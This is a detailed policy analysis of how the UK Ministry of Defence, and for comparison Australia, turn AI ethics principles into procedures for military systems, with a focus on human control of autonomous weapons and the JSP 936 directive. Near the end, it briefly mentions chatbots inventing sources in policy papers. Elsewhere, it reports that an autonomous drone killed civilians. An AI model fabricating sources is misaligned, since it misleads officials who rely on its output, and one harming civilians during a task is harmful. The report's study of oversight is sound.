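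The ethics panel discussed the change the following month, but the UK Ministry of Defence's minutes do not record who raised it or whether anyone objected. Members also noted that "bounded autonomy" would be a key way to manage concerns about adaptive systems. They presumably meant that a system that keeps learning should do so within limits set by people.

Requiring human involvement is weaker than requiring human control. People are involved if they take any part in the process, but they have control only if they could have changed the outcome and knew enough to see when they should. An operator who clicks "approve" every four seconds through a night shift is involved in every strike but probably controls very few. A rule that requires only involvement is therefore easier to satisfy with someone whose presence makes no difference. The term "context-appropriate" does not help much, because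 it means that the right amount varies without giving any way to work it out. The campaigners at Drone Wars UK, quoted in Computer Weekly, call the ministry's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

However, "involvement" may describe military practice better than "control". The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's account releases a bomb at a target that other people chose. People who hear "control" tend to picture someone operating the weapon directly. The wider term draws attention to everyone whose decisions shape the attack, including engineers who finished their work years earlier. The ministry did not treat the two words as opposites in 2022, since it described setting a weapon's limits as a form of control.

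JSP 936 largely fixes this problem by using both phrases, with meaningful human control as the aim and context-appropriate human involvement as the means. In a footnote on autonomous systems, the UK Ministry of Defence requires involvement "which achieves meaningful human control over the operation and effects" of the system. Under this wording, the night-shift operator's clicks would not be enough. It is easy to read the new wording back into the earlier text. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, attributes the combined phrase to the 2022 statement, where it does not appear. The difference matters because the directive is an internal policy, and outside the ministry the government has continued to define its position by involvement alone, as in its 2024 submission to the UN.

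### Three systems under the same principle

Suppose a frigate carries interceptor missiles with an automatic mode. Years in advance, engineers and naval staff decide what the software will treat as an attack, perhaps anything above a certain speed on a course towards the ship. After checking for friendly and civilian aircraft, the captain decides when to switch the mode on, which part of the sky it covers and how far out it may fire. The system then picks targets and fires by itself. An operator can switch it off, but cannot realistically veto a particular shot.

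The ministry accepts this kind of control, so a shot that nobody approved is not a breach. A shot that hits the wrong object is not in itself a breach either, if the people responsible had properly assessed that risk and the duty holder had accepted it. The project team would commit a breach if it named the operator's veto as the means of control when trials had found that nobody could use it in time, because the team would be misstating the limits of the control. Leaving the mode on as the frigate entered a strait beneath a busy air route would also be a breach if nobody had considered its use in such a place. When the context of use changes, JSP 936 requires staff to review how people exert control and who is responsible.

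The second system is a munition that searches for enemy radars for two hours. The commander marks out a box 20 kilometres on each side, loads the signal patterns of the enemy's air-defence radars, sets the time limit and launches. In this example the munition has no radio link, so all human control comes before the launch. A truck-mounted radar driving at 40 kilometres an hour could cover 80 kilometres in two hours and stop almost anywhere in the box, including the yard of a clinic. The commander therefore knows what kind of object the munition will attack and the outer limits of where and when, but not which radar it will be or who will be standing beside it.

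On paper, this munition can satisfy every clause of the responsibility principle. The means of control are the box, the time limit and the list of signals, and the main limitation is that nobody can recall the munition. These controls also fit the requirement in JSP 936 for measures to constrain a system's behaviour. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests limits of place, time or function, but doesn't specify their size. Planning staff are responsible for knowing where civilians are, the supplier for the signal library and the commander for the launch. The duty holder then has to judge whether this control matches the danger, and could sensibly accept the munition over an empty desert but refuse it over a town.

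Some breaches would be clear. The commander might draw a box larger than the area that staff had checked, reuse the desert settings in the town without reviewing them, or not have been told that recall was impossible. It is hard to say which clause is broken if the duty holder considers the matter and accepts two hours over the town in good faith. The laws of war might well forbid the attack under their rules on precautions and proportionality, but the responsibility principle probably adds little in this case, where it is most needed.

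A tool that recommends staff for redeployment raises almost the reverse problem. It might rank 200 aircraft technicians by how well they would fill vacancies at another base, then show a career manager the top ten. The supplier and the ministry's data staff control which records the tool uses and what it counts as a good match. The manager controls the actual postings, has days rather than seconds to think, can phone the people concerned and can usually reverse a mistake. When deciding, the manager therefore has far more control than the commander of the munition has after launch. But the manager never sees the other 190 technicians on the screen, and the ministry worried about this kind of filtering at the start of the principle.

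JSP 936 covers human resources tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and advises staff to identify other sources of information wherever AI gives an operator "advice". Here the manager could ask for the full list of eligible people and their service records. If the manager instead approved whole batches of names without being able to find out why the tool had chosen them, human judgement over the outcome would be nominal, which would arguably be a breach. It would certainly be a breach if nobody was responsible for the ranking. The ministry would also have broken the principle on bias and harm if the tool marked down technicians who had taken parental leave, because past managers had rarely moved them, and nobody had tested for this, even if a person had signed every posting.

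The duty-holder rule fits this tool badly. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 statement describes duty holders as the people who manage activities that could be a risk to life, and posting someone to another base is not normally such an activity. The principle is supposed to apply to back-office systems as well, but it isn't obvious who would have to refuse this tool.

### The reconsideration of 2026

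As far as public documents show, the ministry had not formally changed the 2022 policy by early December 2026, but ministers and officials had openly begun to reconsider it. In February the government launched a review of the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence. On 30 May the Financial Times reported that defence ministers were re-examining whether humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said he favoured a human in the loop but that the forces needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because Britain's adversaries would not care about having one. He insisted that this was consistent with current policy.

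The 2022 statement does not require humans always to choose the targets, although the Financial Times described the existing constraint that way and Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) repeated this two days later. The statement already allows a weapon to select its own target if people have set suitable limits beforehand. Carns pointed out that some British missiles "can fly forward and identify targets and strike them". If taking the human out of the loop means ending live supervision while keeping advance limits, ministers could do it without changing the policy's wording. If it means making human involvement optional, as some officials apparently wanted, they would have to drop the statement's central "must" and the pledge about fully autonomous weapons.

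Both sides of the argument could point to current wars. The Financial Times describes a Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, that looks for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. Because people chose the categories, a British official could call this control through operating limits. But infantry are a much harder category than radars, because soldiers may surrender or be wounded, and the law then protects them. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) states that in July a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first such deaths in the war. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey told the Financial Times that removing people from targeting decisions could "place significant pressure on existing legal frameworks" for responsibility and the protection of civilians. The newspaper also reported international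 lawyers' view that no specific UK commitment explicitly bans doing so.

In a letter to all staff dated 10 June, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the UK defence secretary, John Healey, and the Ministry of Defence's most senior officers and officials wrote that defence must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. They promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and a taskforce whose work would include swarms of uncrewed systems. Near the end of a long list of actions on people and culture, they undertook to "develop MOD's legal and ethical framework for the use of AI", but the letter does not mention who selects targets.

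The government published its defence spending plan on 30 June (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK DIP 2026*). In *The Defence Investment Plan* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), ministers committed over £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years, including £220 million for up to 24 armed autonomous drones to fly alongside Apache helicopters by 2030. They also promised "clear policy frameworks" for dependable AI and for the responsible use of AI. JSP 936 and the 2022 statement now cover roughly those two subjects, so the frameworks could replace or amend both. The promise is one sentence long and does not specify whether the rule on human involvement will stay.

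According to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), Healey resigned as defence secretary over the summer, Wes Streeting soon replaced Healey's successor, Dan Jarvis, and Andy Burnham took over from Keir Starmer as prime minister. The new government signed military AI partnerships with Ukraine in August and the United States in September. Cole and Wilkinson urged it to add safeguards such as mandatory testing. In a written answer of 20 October in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), Uma Kumaran replied for the Foreign Office that the UK "continues to promote safe, legal and ethical" military AI, and announced no new position. Overton was still raising concerns about what Britain's plans would mean for human control in *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), dated 13 November.

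On 30 November Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight, among other things. Taken literally, Burnham's demand is stricter than the 2022 weapons rule, which requires only human involvement, and is hard to reconcile with making that involvement optional. But Burnham was warning about AI that improves itself without human direction, and proposing an international agreement rather than an amendment to the ministry's policy.

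## How the ministry turned the principles into procedures

The five principles do not specify which assessment a project team should carry out, whose approval it needs or when it should stop. The ministry had issued instructions on these points to its own staff by May 2024, and it published them that November. Earlier, when teams had only the principles to work from, it had asked three of them how they were managing.

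### Three project teams

By September 2023 the CDEI and the ministry's AI policy unit had held workshops with three teams that were building or trying out AI. One worked on surveillance and reconnaissance. Another applied AI and automation to command and control, which means directing forces. The third was exploring whether software could predict the redeployment of service personnel. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2023), all three said they wanted to help operators make better decisions, not to replace human decision-making.

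The CDEI found that the teams took ethical risks very seriously. Existing structures and processes already covered some of the principles well, while others needed specific attention. The minute does not list which principles were in each group. Responsibility and reliability were probably among the better covered, since the armed forces named risk owners and tested equipment long before they used AI. Bias was probably covered less well. The teams valued the workshops as a prompt to discuss the principles, which suggests that publishing them fifteen months earlier had not prompted much discussion by itself.

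The centre recommended more guidance on when and how to consider ethics as a system develops. It suggested that this might include an assurance framework, model cards and dataset cards. The framework would set out what evidence a team should collect and how to use it to argue that a system is fit for use. The cards are short records of what a model or dataset is for and where it falls short, written for the next team to use it. The centre also wanted guidance on managing AI risks and wanted the ministry to build the principles into its dealings with suppliers. The ministry has since produced something on each of these, though least on suppliers.

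Members of the ethics panel liked the method. They thought workshops could guard against "ethics washing", or using ethical language as decoration, where checklists alone might not. They worried that knowledge of the risks could get lost when a development team hands a system over to the unit that will use it. They also thought teams might need help when two principles conflict. A simpler model, for example, may be easier for an analyst to understand but worse at finding vehicles.

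The workshops involved only three teams, and the minute does not record how they were chosen. A team that agrees to discuss its ethics with the officials responsible for the policy is probably more conscientious than average, and is likely to present itself that way. As far as the short descriptions show, none of the projects was a weapon, and all three teams intended a person to make the decision. The workshops therefore tried the principles where human control was easiest to keep. They are decent evidence that teams lacked tools, but weak evidence that the principles had changed any designs, since the minute contains no example of a change.

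### What JSP 936 covers

A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a rulebook for the whole of defence, military and civilian. JSP 936 covers "dependable" AI, meaning AI that users can rely on to work safely, securely and correctly in a given setting. In Part 1, the directive, the UK Ministry of Defence uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

The directive applies from the first idea for a system to its disposal. Its scope is deliberately loose, but in general it covers AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, learning algorithms in autonomous systems, and decision-support tools that propose a course of action or plan supplies. Public search engines and predictive text on phones are out of scope, as are common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, provided their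 output carries little risk. Staff remain responsible for how they use such tools and for checking the output.

Several provisions soften the compulsory steps. Teams with older systems should comply as far as they can. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it if they assess and manage the extra risk. In a cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. The note tells organisations that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. This is a sensible way to start, since enforcing every clause from the first day would have stopped a good deal of useful work, but the directive sets no deadline for reaching compliance.

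### Roles and approvals

Each large defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who must ensure that its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. Every project must identify its RAISO, and the senior owner of any medium- or high-risk project must tell the RAISO about it. Large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager and some independent check. The organisation's safety or quality manager may also serve as ethics manager if competent and independent enough.

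Each organisation's executive board must send the ministry's second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The directive also addresses the panel's worry about handovers. When a system moves from development into use, the outgoing RAISO must check that the new organisation has working lines of accountability, and the incoming RAISO must understand and accept the risk.

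A project must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start and again whenever a material change in its scope or outputs could alter the risk. The assessors combine the severity of each possible harm with its likelihood. The overall rating determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |
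| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the investment committee |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, or ministers by exception |

This can send even a cheap project to the top of the department. Previously, a small software purchase might have fallen below the financial threshold for senior approval, however troubling its use.

The directive calls for special attention to weapons and "novel and contentious" uses. On the most natural reading, however, a team must refer them to the central policy unit only if the ethical risk is serious enough to be owned at the top of the department. If so, an army team that rated the ethical risk of its targeting aid as moderate could keep the decision within the army.

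If severe harm is occurring, or significant harm is imminent, ministry staff must safely halt development or use until they can manage the risk. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, they must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

Urgent purchases make these procedures harder to follow. The armed forces have a fast procedure for buying equipment that an operation needs at once, and in May 2024 officials asked the ethics panel how it should work for AI. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), the panel discussed whether a system could make up for missing some of its testing by being easier to explain. This seems optimistic, because the systems that most need testing are often neural networks, whose individual decisions even their designers may be unable to explain. The panel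 also heard the more cautious view that it would be questionable to sacrifice robustness and reliability for speed. The published directive contains no separate procedure for urgent purchases.

### Evidence over a system's life

In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it, and the code back to the requirement. Machine learning often prevents this, because the system's behaviour comes from its training data instead of from code that somebody wrote. The directive therefore relies heavily on testing and monitoring.

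A team building software to find armoured vehicles in drone video, for example, must define the conditions it is for, such as open desert in daylight. The team must produce separate sets of footage for training the model, for testing it during development, and for a separate team to verify the finished product. Testing must cover the whole range of intended conditions, including realistic but difficult cases such as a tank under netting. The team must also show that the software behaves safely outside that range.

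Once the software is in service, staff must monitor both its performance and its surroundings. A unit might take the software to a snowy country, for example, where the results from the desert no longer prove much. If engineers retrain the model on snow, they must retest its old abilities along with the new ones, since retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well. The ministry requires an "appropriate" rate of monitoring and leaves the team to choose it.

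Where AI takes over a task from a person or an older system, the team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of planning vehicle routes, where the team can compare the failures of the old and new methods. The comparison would be much harder for a judgement such as whether a strike would cause excessive civilian harm, because there is no agreed error rate for the people who now make such judgements. In some applications, a team may be unable to gather any convincing evidence. If that leaves too much risk, the ministry forbids the team to adopt AI.

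### Human control in the directive

Under JSP 936, a team must show that people keep meaningful control of a system by analysing which functions people perform and which the machine performs, in every mode and at every level of autonomy. A frigate's interceptor system would need this analysis for both the mode in which the captain approves each shot and the automatic mode. The team must also show that there is no "accountability gap", which the ministry takes to mean that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. For each agreed use, the team must state where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible.

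Like the responsibility principle, the directive sets no minimum level of control, such as how many seconds an operator must have to check a target. The clearest fixed limit on record concerns nuclear weapons. The agency that buys Britain's submarines told the panel in May 2024 that the UK had publicly committed to keeping its nuclear weapons under human control at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use.

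At the same meeting, the panel discussed whether suppliers should build in a "dial" for human involvement, so that users could set suitable limits. A commander could then tighten human control when a system operates over a town and loosen it at sea. But Enemark's warning about switches also applies to dials, because someone under pressure can turn one the wrong way.

In the directive, the UK Ministry of Defence also accepts that it may be impossible to explain to operators how a machine-learning system reached a particular result. It concludes that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance" of the system. An accuracy rate of 97%, for example, is enough for an official deciding whether to buy the software, but it is less helpful to an analyst who needs to know whether a particular result is wrong. The directive recommends teaching users a system's limits so that they trust it only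 as far as is justified, and having a relevant expert check its output when a decision is important or risky.

### The risk toolkit

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, designed a toolkit to help teams with the ethical risk assessment. It presented the toolkit to the ethics panel on 26 September 2024, and the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* describe two stages. Every project begins with a quick assessment of its benefits, ethical risks and possible mitigations. For this, the team uses a template of five questions, question sheets on the principles and a library of earlier cases. If any ethical risk scores medium or higher, the team should consult experts and the people affected. High or very high risks require more senior approval, with support from ethics experts. The team records all this in a log, including the benefits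 it hopes will justify the risk.

The redeployment tool, for example, shows a career manager the ten aircraft technicians it ranks highest for a move to another base. The team rates impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, counting 8 to 14 as medium and 15 or more as high. This scale and the scores below are illustrative.

| Risk | First score | Mitigation | Score if the mitigation works |
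|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks down technicians who took parental leave | 4 × 3 = 12, medium | Delete leave records and compare rankings for people with and without leave | 4 × 1 = 4, low |
| Managers approve the top ten without looking further | 3 × 4 = 12, medium | Show the full list and require a written reason for each posting | 3 × 2 = 6, low |
| Another unit uses the tool to pick people for a combat zone | 5 × 3 = 15, high | Restrict the tool to postings between home bases | 5 × 1 = 5, low |

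The first scores are high enough to bring in experts. A data scientist might point out that deleting leave records achieves little if a nine-month gap in someone's training record still reveals the leave. An employment lawyer might ask how a technician could challenge a posting. The technicians might know that managers already rely on an informal list.

Under JSP 936, the level of approval depends on the last column, which rates the risk that remains if the mitigations "are in place and working as intended". Every risk in that column is low, so the tool could go ahead with approval from within the organisation, even though one risk started high. Some rule of this kind is necessary, because otherwise no amount of care would lower a rating. But optimism about the mitigations can also lower it, and the most common mitigation is a person who is supposed to check the output.

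A team could test that assumption by planting, for example, twenty obviously bad recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the managers reject. If the managers rejected only six, the likelihood of unthinking approval would go back up to 4 and the risk to medium. The directive calls for auditable evidence, which this test would supply, but it does not specifically require such a test.

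An exploratory version of the tool that affected nobody's posting would deserve lower scores. Once managers began to use it for real decisions, it would need a new assessment. The record stays accurate only if somebody notices the change, and the panel discussed whether the whole team or one person should update the log. It also asked where the ministry would find the experts.

The toolkit's levels do not match the directive's. Dstl's presentation used medium, high and very high, while the approvals table runs from minor to critical. The toolkit is supposed to map onto that table, but the minutes do not include the conversion. A team that wanted to avoid senior approval would have an interest in how the levels are converted.

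### Part 2 and later versions

The ministry planned to develop Part 2 of JSP 936, the guidance, during 2024. It said it had already given staff trial versions of several parts, including a template model card and the ethics risk framework. *Supporting Resources*, on a website for training cards, identifies Part 2 as the ethical risk assessment toolkit and describes it as unavailable to the public, though this may change. One of the cards, *How do you identify ethical risk?*, mentions the five-question primer, the case library and one-page guides on consulting people. Outsiders can therefore learn roughly what the toolkit contains, but cannot check how it scores harms.

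Some guidance is public, including the Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners, which Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon describes (Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*). The handbook contains a map of who should escalate a problem to whom, and templates for model cards and for "system cards", which record the risks of the whole system around a model. When Whittaker wrote, its content on law, ethics and governance was still in development.

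The UK Ministry of Defence promised to review the directive at least every two years. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, so a review was due by November 2026, but no later version appears to be public as of early December. The ministry may have reviewed the text without changing it, or may be waiting for the new policy framework on dependable AI that ministers promised in June 2026. Two years is a long interval by the ministry's own account of AI progress. In a June 2026 letter to all staff, its leaders wrote that the capabilities of AI models were doubling every four months. Taken literally, that means capabilities would double six times, a 64-fold increase, between two-yearly reviews.

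### Workshops and cards

Teams also need a way to start the discussions that the forms are meant to record. The software company Kainos, which worked with Dstl on rapid AI experiments for the Defence AI Centre, ran what it calls ethics and harm workshops. At the start of a project, data scientists, designers, testers and others met with the ministry's specialists and a data ethicist to go through the five principles and list possible benefits, harms and ways to reduce the harms. The project team then adopted some of these measures, and the group returned to the list at later stages.

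Kainos reports that the sessions led to plain-language explanations of data, model cards and test plans, and influenced where and when a person came into the loop. This would be better evidence of changed designs than the 2023 workshops offer, but Kainos is a supplier describing its own work, and it doesn't name a system or describe what a design looked like before. The company acknowledges that a team has to repeat the exercise whenever the system gains a new use or becomes part of a larger product.

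A King's College London team under David Whetham, a member of the ethics panel, took a lighter approach. It won a competitive Dstl contract to make training cards with the firm Compass Ethics. Each card has a question for developers to discuss and a code that links to further material. Nine of the questions, in *The UK's AI Principles*, cover what each principle means, how often a team must assess ethical risk and which laws apply. The panel agreed that nobody should use the cards as a box-ticking exercise, and the website carries a warning that they do not replace a risk assessment. The cards may help a young engineer recognise a problem, but they do not give the engineer any power to delay a launch.

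### The senior officers and their first report

By September 2024 the ministry had appointed 18 RAISOs, one for each defence organisation. Officials described them as still "in the foothills". A year later, the ministry published a report on their work that lists 17 organisations, without explaining the difference. The organisations range from the army and navy to the Hydrographic Office, which makes sea charts, and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters.

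According to the report, RAISOs set up processes, oversee training and make sure problems can reach the right people. They do not build, test or certify AI, and they are not responsible for assuring or deploying individual systems. Most risks stay with local project owners, who pass the more serious ones upwards. This arrangement makes sense when an organisation may have dozens of projects, but it means the RAISO is accountable for whether a procedure exists, while somebody else decides whether a given weapon or ranking tool is good enough.

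The ministry based the report on the officers' annual statements and found that responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some were not yet using AI. Most had a good understanding of where they used or planned to use it, and most had sought outside challenge. RAISOs had often relied on specialists with other jobs and needed dedicated support staff, particularly in larger organisations. The report recommends that each unit have working-level officers who can report incidents and pass concerns up, much as safety officers do.

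Every statement identified the shortage of qualified and experienced people as a problem, and the ministry calls it the most significant challenge. The shortage matters for the toolkit because its second stage depends on experts. Officials had told the panel in May 2024 that responsible AI "is not free" and that budgets had to allow for skills, training and technical assurance. Turning high-level policy into guidance for particular uses also "remains an ongoing task", three years after the principles and almost a year after the directive.

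The Ministry of Defence does not say how many AI projects there were, how many fell into each risk rating, or whether anyone had halted or redesigned a system. It concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but this is its own summary of what its organisations said about themselves. The report's final paragraph urges the department to act on its "recommendations", but the published text does not list them.

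One passage in the report also changes the meaning of human involvement. It says that context-appropriate involvement requires a focus on the human "as the accountable actor", and ties the need for human intervention to that person's legal obligations. JSP 936 requires human involvement to achieve control over what a system does. An organisation that followed the report's wording instead could focus on who would answer for a bad posting or a mistaken strike, and give less thought to whether that person could have prevented it.

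Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive from outside in June 2026. As summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they identified eight areas of difficulty, including evidence, ethics and how people and AI interact. They regard JSP 936 as a sound foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. They based their conclusion on a close reading of the directive's requirements, so it shows where teams are likely to struggle more than how often they do. Their findings agree closely with what the RAISOs reported from inside.

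### Suppliers and untracked uses

Many of these systems come from companies, and the directive requires as much confidence in a bought system as in one the ministry builds. Teams must make suppliers demonstrate their competence, and must have documented assurance of where training and test data came from. The clause about contracts is weaker, since staff only "should" consider support over the system's whole life, including access to data and algorithms. If the team with the vehicle-finding software skipped this, it could find when snow came that it had no right to the footage it needed for retraining.

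The RAISOs reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, and the ministry warned that organisations without enough expertise could duplicate work and frustrate suppliers. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, makes the related criticism that recent reforms have sped up procurement but do not necessarily address what is peculiar to AI, and that the ministry still needs contracts that fit how the technology works. The CDEI had recommended building the principles into supplier relationships three years before.

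The ministry has no central record of where staff have used AI in policy documents, and it leaves individuals to verify what the AI produced. Thomas (2026) reported this on 13 November 2026 in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, based on the result of a Freedom of Information request.

This need not breach JSP 936, because ordinary office tools are out of scope when the risk is low. But a precedent invented by a chatbot in a policy paper on rules for drones could mislead more people than one bad output from a drone. For products within its scope, the directive requires a clear statement that AI helped to make them. The ministry followed this rule in the directive itself, noting that AI had helped with the cover page and foreword. Readers of a labelled document know to be careful with it, but without a central record, an official who found that a tool had been inventing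 sources would have no quick way to find the other papers it had been used for.

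## How Australia, the United States, NATO and the UN talks specify human control

The British defence ministry wrote its principles before it looked for working tools, whereas Australia's defence scientists published a checklist and a risk matrix in 2021 and their department issued principles only in 2026. The United States and NATO, unlike the UK, included in their principles that people should be able to shut a system down. At the UN, governments have spent three years drafting a list of what a state should limit before it launches an autonomous weapon.

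### The Canberra workshop

From 30 July to 1 August 2019, 104 people from 45 organisations met in Canberra to discuss what ethical AI would mean for Australian defence. They came from the Department of Defence, other government agencies, civil society, universities and industry, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. The group, the department's research arm, led the workshop with the air force's Plan Jericho and a research centre for trusted autonomous systems. The Australian Department of Defence (2019) announced that the discussions covered everything from weapons to business management, about the same range as the British principles.

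The organisers asked participants for evidence-backed hypotheses about ethical AI and for ways to manage the risks on real projects. After further consultation inside defence, four authors published the results in February 2021. They sorted 20 topics under five headings, called facets.

| Facet | Its question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Education; command |
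| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Effectiveness; integration; transparency; human factors; scope; confidence; resilience |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Safety; testing; suppliers; national self-reliance ("sovereign capability"); misuse and other risks; people whose data the system uses; steps an operator must complete before acting ("authority pathway") |
| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | Protected symbols and surrender; de-escalation |
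| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Explainability; accountability |

Human control falls under governance here, and responsibility has its own heading. This is roughly the split that Taddeo, Moyes and Ekelhof wanted in London, but the sorting was not very principled. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) report in *Case Study* that participants argued about where topics belonged, and that accountability could reasonably have gone under any of the five headings.

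The law facet is more concrete than anything in the British principles. A team has to consider whether its system would recognise a red cross on a roof or a soldier with raised hands. Most of the other topics are much broader. Because the facets are questions, a team cannot breach them, and it could answer "How is AI controlled?" by reporting almost no control and still have used the method correctly.

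The Defence Science and Technology Group described the topics as the product of a single workshop and recommended more workshops with more people. It added that the method did not represent the views of the Australian government. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) presented the method as a starting point for possible policy and doctrine. The British ministry, by contrast, was about to commit itself publicly to its principles.

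### A checklist, a matrix and a plan

The method includes three tools for project teams, one of which is a six-step checklist. A team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, and how the AI and its operators will work together, including how the team will guard against misuse. It then states which ethical or legal frameworks it will use, brings in subject experts, and tests the system in ways suited to the risk.

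The second tool, the risk matrix, is a running record of what the team will do about each ethical risk, who will do it and by when. This makes it harder for the team to agree that a risk exists and then neglect it. The third is the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, a formal document for programmes whose risks are too serious for a checklist.

The British risk toolkit works similarly, but only the Australian scientists published theirs, so suppliers, journalists and other governments can read it and raise objections.

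### One operator and seventeen vehicles

Gaetjens and her co-authors were the first to formally apply the method, using an imagined system that lets one person command many uncrewed vehicles. They based the system on Allied IMPACT, a research system built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 vehicles of different kinds. Each vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so the operator was doing the work of about 68 people.

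The operator controls the vehicles by calling "plays", as in American football. When the operator calls "inspect a point", for example, the software suggests a vehicle and a route for the operator to approve. Other modules check plans against airspace rules, carry out routine tasks without needing approval, and take the operator through nine required steps before a weapon is released. If the operator divided their attention equally, each vehicle would get about three and a half seconds a minute, so most of the control has to come from how engineers and commanders set up the software.

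The imagined version could also track the operator's eyes and voice for signs of overload, then hold back information or take over some tasks. This might well improve performance, but it complicates accountability. Suppose the software delays a report that a fishing boat has drifted close to a target because the operator is busy, and the operator then approves a strike. The operator made the decision and had the power to refuse, but the software had withheld the information that would have given them a reason to. Gaetjens and colleagues raise the same worry about the menu of plays. An operator might see a better course of action but be unable to take it because the system does not offer it.

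The study's main finding was that defence needed an accountability framework to settle when operators and commanders would be accountable for decisions made by or with AI, and what would be fair. An officer who receives a proposal in ordinary staff work can assume that a chain of people has assessed it, but there may be no such chain behind an AI recommendation. The study therefore asks how much the person who authorises an action must know about where the recommendation came from, whether engineers should share the responsibility, and whether operators would carry more of it than their rank justifies. It also asks which decisions a machine may make at all. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts had named that question as a focus of the workshop in 2019, so the method had evidently not settled it.

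The study found two other gaps in policy, one in training and one in data. Operators and commanders needed training in when to trust such a system, and designers needed to learn when their military colleagues would be held responsible for what it did. Defence also lacked a consistent policy on collecting and using data for AI. The study advised developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the best, because a slower one that reasons more like a person may help the operator judge its advice.

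These are good questions, but the trial was small. It had one full-time researcher for about three months, nobody deployed the system, and the team used only parts of the checklist. Two of the six experts interviewed were co-authors of the study, and one of them, Kate Devitt, had also co-written the method. The authors acknowledge that they had no time to check existing policies thoroughly, so some of the gaps may have been smaller than they looked.

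The trial also exposed weaknesses in the method. Twenty topics were too many for a small team, so the authors suggested first rating each topic from 1 to 3 for the system being assessed and concentrating on those rated 3. They also wanted a glossary, since "ethical risk" had no definition, and more direct links between the facets and the tools, because a team could have a long discussion under the five headings and still not know where it belonged in the checklist.

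### Athena AI

A second case is Athena AI, a product that a company was building. The software looks for people and objects that an attacker is not allowed to target, such as civilians, wounded soldiers, people surrendering and buildings with protected symbols, and alerts the operator. It is a decision-support system, so a person still decides whether to attack.

A former military lawyer wrote scenarios involving hard targeting decisions. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers then discussed how software might help someone apply the law in them. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) report in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* that this work produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. At every milestone, the team goes through its risk matrix and checks whether it has reduced each risk, designed it out or still needs to monitor it.

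The Athena case is better evidence than the imagined system that a team can use the tools under commercial pressure, but it is weak evidence that they make a product safer. Stephen Bornstein, the second author, is from the company, and four of the other five authors are from Trusted Autonomous Systems, the research centre that co-sponsored the workshop. Some of the tools came out of the Athena project, so they were almost certain to fit it. The article gives no error rates. Someone deciding whether to rely on Athena would want to know how often it misses a surrendering soldier, because an operator who has come to expect an alert may take its absence as permission.

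### Australia's policy in 2026

Australia had no AI governance framework specifically for defence when Devitt and Copeland surveyed the field in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (2022). The Australian Department of Defence issued one in March 2026, titled *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It requires that the use of AI be lawful, follow five principles, and be subject to controls in proportion to the risk.

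The five principles are that AI should be accountable, explainable, human-centric, reliable and secure, and designed to mitigate bias and harm. They match the British five almost one for one and have little in common with the Canberra facets. The department names two civilian Australian frameworks as its sources and does not include the workshop's method in its list of related documents. Seven years after the workshop, its influence on the policy is hard to find, although people who attended may have brought some of its ideas into the drafting.

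The accountability framework that Gaetjens and her co-authors wanted now exists, at least in outline. Each AI capability must have an Accountable Officer for its current stage of life. When a capability moves from purchase into service, for example, a new officer takes over. The outgoing officer must first explain its risks, limitations and "control model" (how people control the system), and the department must document the transfer. An officer may delegate the work but remains accountable, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

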